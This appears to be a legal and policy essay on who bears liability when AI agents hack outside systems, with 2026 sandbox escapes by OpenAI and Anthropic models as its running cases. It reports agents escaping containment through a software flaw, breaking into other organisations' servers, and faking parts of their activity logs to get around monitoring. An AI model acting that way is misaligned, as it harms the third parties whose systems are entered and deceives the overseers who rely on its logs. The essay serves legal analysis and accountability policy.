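Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) suggests that a company could face liability for reckless damage if it deliberately disabled its safeguards and left a network connection open. OpenAI did roughly that in July. Its test environment connected to the outside world only through another company's software, in which the agents found a flaw on 9 July. But in this offence, recklessness is enough only for the damage. A prosecutor must first prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without permission, and no employee seems to have done so.

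Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that federal prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who once headed a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the present Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Sokhansanj (2026) thinks in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that Congress may need to act, because hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in.

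Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate hearing on 30 September that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident would produce something like an indictment containing a confession. He is right about the acts, but the substitution also adds the missing element of intent, because an employee would have known what they were doing. Ohm also accepted that the need to prove intent could limit hacking law, and he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

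The rule that software is its user's instrument stops a company from disowning its agent in a civil case, but in a criminal case it leaves nobody with a guilty mind, since an instrument doesn't have one. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes how this gap in liability could widen if agents hire people through sites such as Upwork. A user asks for something legal, the agent decides to commit a crime, and the people it hires each do a small job without knowing what it is for.

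Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, argues that only the first company to have such an incident can claim surprise. After a second, third or fourth, he told Johnson, another one is at least "knowing". His argument is strong for recklessness but weaker for the CFAA. A delivery company knows that its drivers will hit somebody this year, but it doesn't knowingly hit a particular pedestrian. The date when managers learned of an earlier incident may also be contested. Dickinson Wright reports that independent researchers have tied OpenAI's agents to a May 2026 attack on RubyGems, a registry of software packages. OpenAI says it is investigating. Even if the researchers are right, the attack would count against OpenAI's managers only from the day they learned of it.

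Prosecutors don't seem eager to test these arguments. The FBI had not publicly announced an investigation by 24 September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026). FBI director Kash Patel suggested that the bureau would concentrate on people who create models to commit crimes. A June 2026 executive order likewise told the Justice Department to prioritize action against bad actors who use AI agents, as Baker McKenzie (2026) notes.

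The CFAA also lets victims sue, but it rules out civil claims for negligent software design. That exclusion would probably apply to a victim's claim that OpenAI had built or tested its agents carelessly.

### What a company knows

A company has no mind, so courts look at the state of mind of its employees. In *New York Central v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court let prosecutors hold a company responsible for crimes that its employees commit at work and at least partly for its benefit. Guilt is easiest to prove when one employee had the entire required state of mind, but in a large AI company, different teams usually hold different pieces of the relevant information.

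In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank did not report the withdrawals. The judge told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew. If one employee saw the cheques and another knew the reporting rule, the bank knew both. The appeals court agreed, because companies divide knowledge when they divide work. Another appeals court rejected this approach in *United States v. Science Applications International* (2010), a civil fraud case, because it could make a company liable for knowing fraud when no employee knew that anything was false.

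Combining what different people at OpenAI knew would help a prosecutor show that the company was reckless. One team knew in May that agents had reached the internet. The testers knew they were telling agents to hack without the usual safeguards. Executives knew that monitoring was inadequate, if the employees' allegations are true. But even combined, this knowledge does not amount to knowing on 11 July that the agents were inside Hugging Face's servers.

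Deliberate ignorance can count as knowledge. The Supreme Court explained in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) that the defendant must have believed a fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A manager who turned off monitoring to avoid seeing break-ins might meet this test, but one who did so to save computing power probably wouldn't.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

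On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill to fill this gap. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the bill would set separate standards for operators (the bill's term for deployers) and developers. It would apply CFAA provisions to an operator that knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack but failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

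Since an AI agent can't be reckless in the legal sense, a court would have to decide whose recklessness matters. Hawley seems to mean the operator's. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes an op-ed in which he wrote that users would be liable when they "deploy the agents in a reckless way".

The developer's standard is tougher. "Had reason to know" is close to negligence, which is an unusual basis for sending someone to prison. In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to read a negligence standard into a criminal statute that didn't mention one, though Congress can generally write one into a statute. But under this standard, a developer couldn't escape liability by skipping its tests. If rivals' similar models can hack, the developer has reason to know that its own probably can too.

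OpenAI would have been both operator and developer in July. It plainly knew that its agents could hack, because it was measuring how well. Switching off the models' refusals was not necessarily unreasonable either, since a test with refusals on would partly measure the refusals. A prosecutor would therefore focus on what OpenAI used in their place. It could have removed the network link, run the monitoring it already used elsewhere, or stopped after the alert of 27 June. OpenAI could answer that it had isolated the agents and that they escaped through an unexpected flaw. That answer explains the escape but not the missing monitors, so the company would probably have had a difficult case to defend. (The Constitution bars retroactive criminal laws, so the bill couldn't apply to the July incident itself.)

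Anthropic's incidents would raise the same issue in a simpler form. The company had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left some test environments connected. Mondaq reports that two of the three organisations the models broke into hadn't noticed the intrusions. Telling a model it is offline is a poor safeguard if nobody checks that it is, and checking a network connection takes very little effort.

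Murphy says the heads of AI companies would have to develop responsibly or "face prison time", and Hawley says the bill would increase criminal penalties. If the bill used the CFAA's existing sentence for reckless damage, the maximum for a first offence would usually be five years. To convict a chief executive rather than just the company, a prosecutor would have to connect the missing safeguard to something the executive personally decided or knew, unless the law made executives liable because of their position.

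The bill would also let the US attorney general and state attorneys general sue to block operators and developers that commit, attempt or conspire to commit a hacking offence. This would give state officials a more direct route to an injunction than consumer protection law. Dickinson Wright reports that Congress had not passed the bill by 9 November. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for AI legislation, but considers the timing and scope of any law uncertain while another party holds the White House.

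### Penalties for employees

Representative Ro Khanna said in September that people who create an AI that does illegal things should face "liability or criminal sanction", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026). His planned Human Control Over AI Act would go further than Hawley and Murphy by punishing conduct before any harm occurs. It would penalise developers who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, or knowingly deploy an unauthorised system, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*, which cites CNBC. Crowell & Moring describes these as penalties on company employees. As of mid-November, Khanna had not introduced the bill.

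This approach avoids the problem of intent, because an engineer who turns off a logging system normally does so deliberately. But testers sometimes have a good reason to disable a safeguard, so the final text would need an exception for approved tests. It would also need to cover the manager who ordered the change, or a junior engineer could go to prison for a change made to meet someone else's deadline.

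Another bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for violations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs*.

### The responsible corporate officer

Krook proposes holding developers accountable for public harm and systemic risks through strict liability offences, which don't require proof of intent. American food and drug law already has such offences for both companies and executives. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), a drug company had shipped mislabelled and adulterated medicine. The jury convicted its president but not the company, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction without proof that he knew about the shipments.

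The Court clarified the doctrine in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse and later in its Baltimore warehouse, and Park said he had left the problem to subordinates he trusted. The Court upheld his conviction because his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation and he had failed to do so. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation. His fine was $250, but in 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month jail sentences for two executives of an egg company whose eggs had spread salmonella.

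Prosecutors can't use the doctrine against an AI executive just because a launch was careless. They need a statute that makes the company's conduct a crime without proof of intent. Congress could write one, such as a law making it a misdemeanour to deploy a frontier model before completing legally required tests. A chief executive who approved such a launch would then struggle to argue that they had no power to prevent it.

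### The UK's Senior Managers Regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, Parliament wanted to stop senior bankers from saying that a failure was somebody else's responsibility. Since March 2016, every senior manager at a British bank has needed a regulator's approval and a written statement of what they are responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can fine or ban the manager responsible for that area, but it must show that the manager didn't take the steps that someone in their position could reasonably take to prevent the breach.

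In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 over a rushed computer project. TSB had moved its customers to a new system in April 2018, and many then had trouble using their accounts. Abarca had relied on a supplier's assurances that it was ready without making sure that the bank tested them properly. An AI executive who accepted a one-line report that "the tests are fine" could make the same mistake.

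In the UK, a senior manager can go to prison for up to seven years for a decision that causes a bank to fail, if they knew of that risk and their conduct fell far below what anyone could reasonably expect. This is close to criminalising reckless speed in banking. The offence is hard to prove because the prosecutor must show awareness of the risk, very bad conduct and causation together.

### Directors' duties in Delaware

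Many large American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company, are incorporated in Delaware. Under *In re Caremark* (1996) and later cases, their directors must try in good faith to set up a system for reporting serious legal and safety problems to the board. They breach this duty if they make no such effort, or if they have a system but consciously ignore its reports. The judge in *Caremark* said this kind of claim might be the hardest in corporate law for a plaintiff to win.

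Plaintiffs have had more success since *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which followed a listeria outbreak at the ice cream maker Blue Bell that killed three people. The company's board had no committee on food safety and no regular schedule for discussing it, so the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit proceed. In 2021 a judge let shareholders sue Boeing's directors over two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and the judge found it plausible that directors had ignored the warning from the first crash. The directors settled for $237.5m, which insurers paid to Boeing, and none of it went to the families of the dead.

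OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, so a shareholder would have difficulty claiming that its board made no effort. It would be better to show that the committee received a serious warning and did nothing. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that officers, like directors, have oversight duties. A chief executive who hid the head of testing's warning from the board could therefore be sued personally.

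The company in the opening example planned six weeks of tests but shipped after one week. The chief executive who approved that would be held to a different standard under each of the three models.

| | Responsible corporate officer | Senior Managers Regime | Delaware oversight duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings the case | A prosecutor | A regulator | Shareholders, for the company |
| What they must show | The company committed the offence, and the executive had power to prevent it | A breach in the executive's area, and no reasonable steps to prevent it | Bad faith, such as ignoring a known warning |
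| What the executive should do before launch | Make sure that every legally required test is complete | Find out what the other five weeks were for, and have someone independent check the answer | Tell the board about the warning and act on it |
| Could it apply to an AI launch in 2026? | Only if an existing statute supplied the offence | No, except at a financial firm | Yes, for a Delaware company |

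The British model fits reckless speed best because liability under it depends on what the executive did to learn about the risk. The American criminal doctrine is harsher, but a case under it is simpler to prove, and Delaware's duty is the most lenient toward honest carelessness.

### Bonuses and the duties of a public benefit corporation

A board can also influence a launch date through pay. Suppose the chief executive of the imaginary $900bn company owns $500m of its shares. The first month of delay costs the company $1bn, or about $0.6m of that stake, but cuts the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.61%. If a disaster would make the shares worthless, that reduction is worth about $2m to the chief executive, who therefore has a financial reason to wait. A $5m bonus for launching on time would make it more profitable for the chief executive to launch without the delay.

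Taking back the bonus after a disaster would barely help, because a 0.39-percentage-point change in the chance of having to repay $5m is worth about $20,000. The board would do better to pay the bonus only when the tests are finished, or to recover it from anyone who skipped them, whether or not anything went wrong.

American stock exchange rules require a listed company to recover executives' incentive pay if it has to correct its financial statements, but not if it ships a dangerous product. Companies can go further voluntarily, as Wells Fargo and Boeing did after scandals. Wells Fargo took back tens of millions of dollars from two executives after its staff opened accounts without customers' permission. In 2024, after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, Boeing tied 60% of annual bonuses in its commercial aircraft division to safety and quality.

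Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations. Under Delaware law, their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter, but they owe no enforceable duty to members of the public. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and at a listed company they need to hold 2% of the shares or $2m worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, the threshold is about 24,000 shares. The directors normally win if they were informed, had no personal interest in the decision, and made one that some sensible person could approve.

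OpenAI accepted a stricter rule in October 2025, when Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, allowed its restructuring. One condition was that directors consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. A director who voted to shorten safety tests for the sake of revenue would violate that condition, but the public would depend on an attorney general to enforce it.

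### Whether personal liability changes conduct

The best natural experiment on personal liability comes from nineteenth-century New England, where bank managers could lose their own money if their bank failed. New marriage laws protected wives' property from their husbands' creditors, but only for couples who married after the change. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compares banks whose managers married before the change with banks whose managers married after it. Banks whose managers had the protection borrowed more, broke lending rules more often, and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of the 1870s. The effect was largest when the wife was rich. This is good evidence that the risk of personal loss makes managers more careful, though those bankers faced financial ruin and today's executives usually have insurance.

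Akey and Appel's *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021) gives a clearer estimate, but for parent companies rather than managers. It examined a 1998 Supreme Court decision that made it harder to make parent companies pay to clean up their subsidiaries' pollution. Subsidiaries whose parents gained protection increased toxic emissions by 5% to 9% compared with others, mainly because they invested less in pollution controls.

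The evidence on modern executives is weaker. When the PRA evaluated the Senior Managers Regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. But firms have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules work, and the survey had no comparison group. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2016), a review of 58 studies of corporate crime, found the most consistent deterrent effect when authorities combined several measures. That is a reason to doubt that a prison term would do much to deter executives in an industry that nobody inspects.

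### Scapegoats, silence and recruitment

The usual objection to personal liability is that companies will blame someone junior. After the 737 MAX crashes, federal prosecutors charged one individual, former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, and no senior executives. A jury acquitted Forkner in 2022. The British regime makes it harder to shift blame by recording who is responsible before anything goes wrong. A statute that punishes whoever disabled a safeguard helps companies blame junior staff, because the person logged as disabling it will usually be an engineer.

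Liability can also discourage people from writing down what they know. This is most likely when a conviction requires proof of knowledge, since an executive who never hears about a danger is then safer than one who does. The Supreme Court didn't require that proof in *Dotterweich*, though, and under the British test an executive can be at fault for failing to ask. Laws like these give executives a reason to seek bad news early, while they can still delay the launch. But their subordinates may hesitate to report it if they could go to prison too.

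Careful people may also refuse the job. *Does Personal Liability Deter Individuals from Serving as Independent Directors?* (Naaraayanan and Nielsen, 2021) found that after India increased directors' liability for corporate misconduct, people became less willing to serve on boards, especially at companies with more legal risk. Those boards most need careful directors. Higher pay might bring some of them back, but it would also attract people who worry less about prison. A clear defence would help more. A legislature could write one into the statute to protect executives who can show that they read the test results, asked about the gaps and delayed the launch when the answers were bad.

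## Duties to disclose, and protection for employees who report

Prosecutors, shareholders and victims can act only on what they find out, and most of the evidence about a rushed launch stays inside the company. Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish some of it. New York will do the same from 1 January 2027, and the European Union expects developers to tell its regulator much more than they tell the public. Employees know much of what companies don't disclose, and some recent laws protect those who report it.

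### From a promise to a penalty

Suppose the company in the opening example, which shipped its agent after one week of a six-week test plan, is large enough to fall under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), would apply to it in four steps.

SB 53 requires the company to publish a safety framework that describes how it handles catastrophic risks, and then to follow it. If the framework promises to check every agent for break-outs before deployment, the company breaks it by shipping in week one, because those checks were due in week four. But the law lists only ten subjects that a framework must address and leaves nearly all of the content to the company, so the company could instead promise "appropriate testing", which is almost impossible to break.

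By launch day the company must also publish a transparency report. It has to summarise the company's risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators took part, so outsiders can compare what the company did with what it promised. If a critical safety incident follows, the company has 15 days from discovering it to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. Finally, the attorney general can sue for up to $1m per violation if the company broke its framework, failed to publish or report something, or made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. (The company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable.)

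Under SB 53, the company in the example would probably not have to report that its agent wiped a supplier's records. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1bn of property, and three of its four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm. The penalty is also tiny compared with the cost of delay, so the company has more reason to worry about how customers, journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers will use its documents.

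The developer could also change its promise. SB 53 requires only that a developer publish the new version of its framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change, so it could apparently drop the break-out tests on Monday, launch on Tuesday and give its reasons the following month. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause and published its reasons at the same time.

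Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, written with Scott Singer and eleven others for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends this light approach as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Governments that regulate AI too early may entrench bad rules, while governments that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Making companies disclose what they know produces evidence for better laws later. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Neither argument shows that disclosure is enough, and the Carnegie report says that SB 53 should not be the final chapter. (Of the people who contributed to that report, one has since joined Anthropic, one OpenAI, and one the Office of Emergency Services.)

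### California, New York and the European Union compared

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies most of SB 53's definitions. Its final wording is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

*Overview of the Code of Practice* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) explains that developers can show they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act by following the voluntary code of practice or in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the drafting of the code's safety and security chapter, which covers only the most capable models (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025).

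| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | AI Act duties since August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model; the main duties apply only above $500m in annual revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
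| What the public sees | Safety framework, and a transparency report by launch day | The same | Summaries, where they are needed to assess or reduce a risk |
| What only officials see | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments | The same | The full framework, a report on each model before release, and incident reports |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cyberattacks, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
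| Internal deployment | The framework must cover it; the state gets a summary every three months or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | The same, but the state must agree to a different schedule | Risk assessment begins during development, but a model that never reaches the EU market may escape |
| Largest fine | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

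The EU code gives officials more information than either American law. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) highlights the report that a developer must send to the EU's AI Office before putting a model on the market. The developer must explain in it why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and how it decided to go ahead. California officials get only the summaries available to the public.

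Under both American laws, every developer of a frontier model must report critical safety incidents, but the attorney general can fine only those with more than $500m in revenue. A start-up with billions of dollars in investment but little revenue could train a dangerous model and conceal an incident without owing a penalty under either law.

Both laws were also stronger as first drafted. Late amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum fine from $10m, narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm, and made internal-use assessments confidential, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to industry lobbying. New York's original bill allowed fines of $10m for a first violation and $30m for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety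 and transparency bill*. It also banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*. The final text has no such ban.

New York added one requirement of its own. Before developing or deploying a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a statement that identifies the company, its main owners and someone to answer officials' questions. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, a small amount for a large developer.

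### SB 1047 and the duty of care

A much tougher California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Under the bill, a developer could have followed its own framework perfectly and still have broken the law if the framework was careless.

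The attorney general could have sued before anyone was hurt if a violation created an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty for a violation that caused harm or such a threat could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $1bn of computing, the maximum first penalty would have been $100m, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53.

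The bill covered models by training compute and cost. Critics worried that this threshold would go out of date, catching routine projects while missing smaller models that more efficient training had made dangerous (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Newsom made a similar objection in his veto message, writing that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

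AEI's point about fast-changing technology is a good objection to a statute that lists required tests, but a weaker one to a duty of reasonable care, because what counts as reasonable changes as developers learn more. The better objection to that duty is that nobody could say in advance what it required, so a cautious company might have delayed useful models for fear of a lawsuit. SB 53 mentions "due care" only in its introductory findings, where it has no legal force.

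### The 2026 break-ins

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

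That exclusion may be narrower than KQED suggests. One category of critical safety incident covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, except in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, which is a different behaviour. Two weeks after Snow spoke, the METR and Redwood investigators reported that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. The category also requires the deception to show a materially greater risk of 50 deaths or $1bn in damage, and OpenAI could argue that it did not. So Snow may have been right, but because of the size of the risk rather than because the agents were taking a test.

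State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Its definition of a reportable incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if that increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but since the attack it has called for a stronger SB 53.

The EU code lists cyberattacks among its reportable incidents, though Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* finds the code's reporting criteria unclear. It's also unclear whether the code covers the unreleased research model that did most of the hacking. Even if it did, the five-day reporting deadline would have made no difference, because OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly the day after it linked the attack to its agents.

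A reporting duty would matter more for incidents that companies keep quiet about. Mission Local reports that in September Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the previously undisclosed hijacking of a German website in May. By late July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their models had escaped containment. KQED points out that the other developers' silence doesn't prove that their models had stayed contained.

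A deadline that starts on discovery also favours companies that don't look for incidents. New York partly addresses this by starting its 72-hour deadline when a developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even if nobody there has concluded that one has. But a developer without monitoring may never learn those facts. Companies may also fear that a report will count against them. The European Commission has tried to reassure them that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but victims' lawyers may argue otherwise.

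### Enforcement so far

No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026. There is also no public record of any incident report about the break-ins, but that is little evidence that none was filed, because SB 53 exempts such reports from California's public records law. The state's first annual summary, with the companies' names removed, is due in January 2027. "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee on privacy and consumer protection, said at the August hearing.

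In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by breaking its own framework when it released GPT‑5.3‑Codex, Fortune reported. OpenAI was treating the model as a "High" cybersecurity risk. The group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving or sabotaging the company, and that OpenAI hadn't applied them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods. It said it was confident it had complied.

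OpenAI may have been right, but the dispute shows how much a company gains from writing the rule it has to follow. If its promise is ambiguous, it can argue afterwards about what the promise meant. The Midas Project can't ask a judge to decide whether OpenAI broke its promise, because only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives AI developers a point for each of 100 disclosure indicators they satisfy. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, partly because the researchers changed some indicators and added companies. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The index covers disclosure about training data, computing and use as well as safety, but it doesn't measure compliance with SB 53. A company can earn points for candidly describing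 a bad practice.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades nine companies on safety twice a year. Its mid-2026 assessment found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models approached certain limits, according to KQED. Removing a promise makes it easier for a developer to comply with SB 53, so a good compliance record could coexist with falling standards.

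### What the documents leave out about speed

A developer can meet every publication duty in SB 53 and the RAISE Act without revealing that it hurried. Neither law requires it to disclose how many days the tests took, which planned tests it skipped, or whether it moved the launch to beat a rival. The public learned from a lawsuit, filed after a death, of the alleged decision to launch GPT‑4o a day before Google's event.

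A better rule would require each transparency report to include a short testing history. If the managers in the opening example had shipped to meet their release date, the rule would have required them to write something like this.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How much testing did you plan when training ended, and how much did you finish? | 42 days planned, 7 finished |
| Which planned tests did you skip, and why? | Five weeks' worth, including the break-out tests, to keep the launch date |
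| Did you test the version you released? | An earlier version for two of the seven days |
| Did the launch date change, and what prompted it? | No change |
| Did anyone responsible for safety object? | Yes, the head of testing, in writing |

The third answer matters because developers sometimes test an unfinished version of a model and then keep training it. The fourth shows that asking about launch dates isn't enough, since the company in the example kept its date and dropped the tests.

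Companies could get round the rule by planning fewer tests. A regulator could make that harder by collecting the plan before training ends, when managers don't yet know how far ahead their rivals are. The list of skipped tests is more useful than the number of days, because counting days alone would penalise a company that had automated its tests and finished six weeks' work in one. A company might reasonably object to telling rivals its launch timetable, so it could give the details to officials before the launch and publish them afterwards.

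New York may not need another statute to require a testing history. Section 1429 of the RAISE Act lets the new office in the state's Department of Financial Services consider additional reporting and publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. A developer might sue, arguing that a testing history goes beyond what the legislature intended, but the section is broad and its examples are expressly not a complete list.

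### Misleading investors

Misleading safety statements can cost a company far more than $1m if investors relied on them. Under Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, investors can sue over a statement that is materially false or that misleads by omission. They must prove that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was, that they relied on it, and that it caused their loss. The rule also covers sales of shares in private companies such as OpenAI.

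Anthropic faces a stricter rule now that it has sold shares to the public. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, a company is liable for a material misstatement in its registration statement even if it was careful. Directors and underwriters can avoid liability by showing that they investigated properly. If the statement had misdescribed Anthropic's testing and the shares had then fallen from the offer price of $83 to $50, buyers who could trace their shares to the offering could claim up to $33 a share, unless Anthropic proved that something else had caused the fall. Someone who had paid $111.50 on the first day could claim no more than that, because section 11 doesn't cover anything paid above the offer price.

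A risk warning can also mislead investors if what it warns of has already happened. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent company because it had described security flaws as a possible risk when it had already found one in its social network, Google+. A developer would risk the same claim if it told investors that its agents "could" break into outside systems after they had already done so.

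Securities law can be used against companies accused of misleading investors about safety. In 2022 Boeing paid $200m, and its former chief executive Dennis Muilenburg paid $1m, to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that they had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX after the plane's first crash. Neither admitted wrongdoing.

Investors can't sue simply because a company tested too little. Courts usually dismiss claims over vague boasts such as "safety is our priority". The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that silence supports the usual claim under Rule 10b-5 only if it makes another statement misleading. A company's lawyers therefore have reason to keep its promises few. Laws like SB 53 limit that option by making companies publish specific statements, which investors can then hold them to. Any damages go to people who lost money on shares, and the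 company's other shareholders indirectly pay them. The victims of an accident get nothing from these cases.

### Employees who report

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between signing a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and losing the equity they had already earned, which for some was most of their wealth. The agreement forbade them to mention its existence. Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and the company released former employees from the promise. That June, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't protect them well, because those laws focus on illegal conduct and much of what worried them was legal.

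SB 53 partly addresses that complaint. It protects certain employees who reasonably believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, whether or not the company is breaking the law. They can report the danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager with power over them or over the problem. If the company fires an employee after a report, the employee only has to show that the report was a contributing factor. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the employee anyway.

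SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It excludes contractors, whom the legislature removed late in the process, though they run some of the tests. Winshell (2025) criticises this narrowing in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The title slightly overstates the problem, because California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a breach of the law to the government or to a manager. SB 53 made it a breach for a large developer to ignore its own framework, so an engineer without a safety job is also protected when reporting that the company skipped a promised test.

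Neither law's ban on retaliation would have helped the OpenAI employees who told the New York Times that executives had set aside their e-mailed warnings, because it doesn't require anyone to consider a warning. SB 53 does require large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, update the person who used it every month, and share reports with officers and directors at least every three months. A warning sent that way would have reached OpenAI's directors, who could breach their duty under Delaware law by consciously ignoring it. An executive who receives a warning by e-mail need not pass it on, and SB 53 doesn't protect an employee who then takes the e-mail to a newspaper.

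Other jurisdictions protect different groups. New York's final RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on the state's general law. Connecticut's 2026 AI law, SB 5, focuses on whistleblower protection and internal channels for reporting risks, according to Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, though it is much less useful to workers in the United States. It protects contractors, job applicants and shareholders as well as employees, and in some circumstances people who go to the press.

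The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, would apply across the United States. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a breach of federal law or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. They could complain to the Department of Labor, go to federal court if the department took more than 180 days, and get their job back with double back pay if they won. Employers couldn't make them sign these rights away, as OpenAI might have tried to do in its exit agreements. The bill had not become law by early December 2026 and will lapse with the current Congress in January.

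### Federal attempts to override state laws

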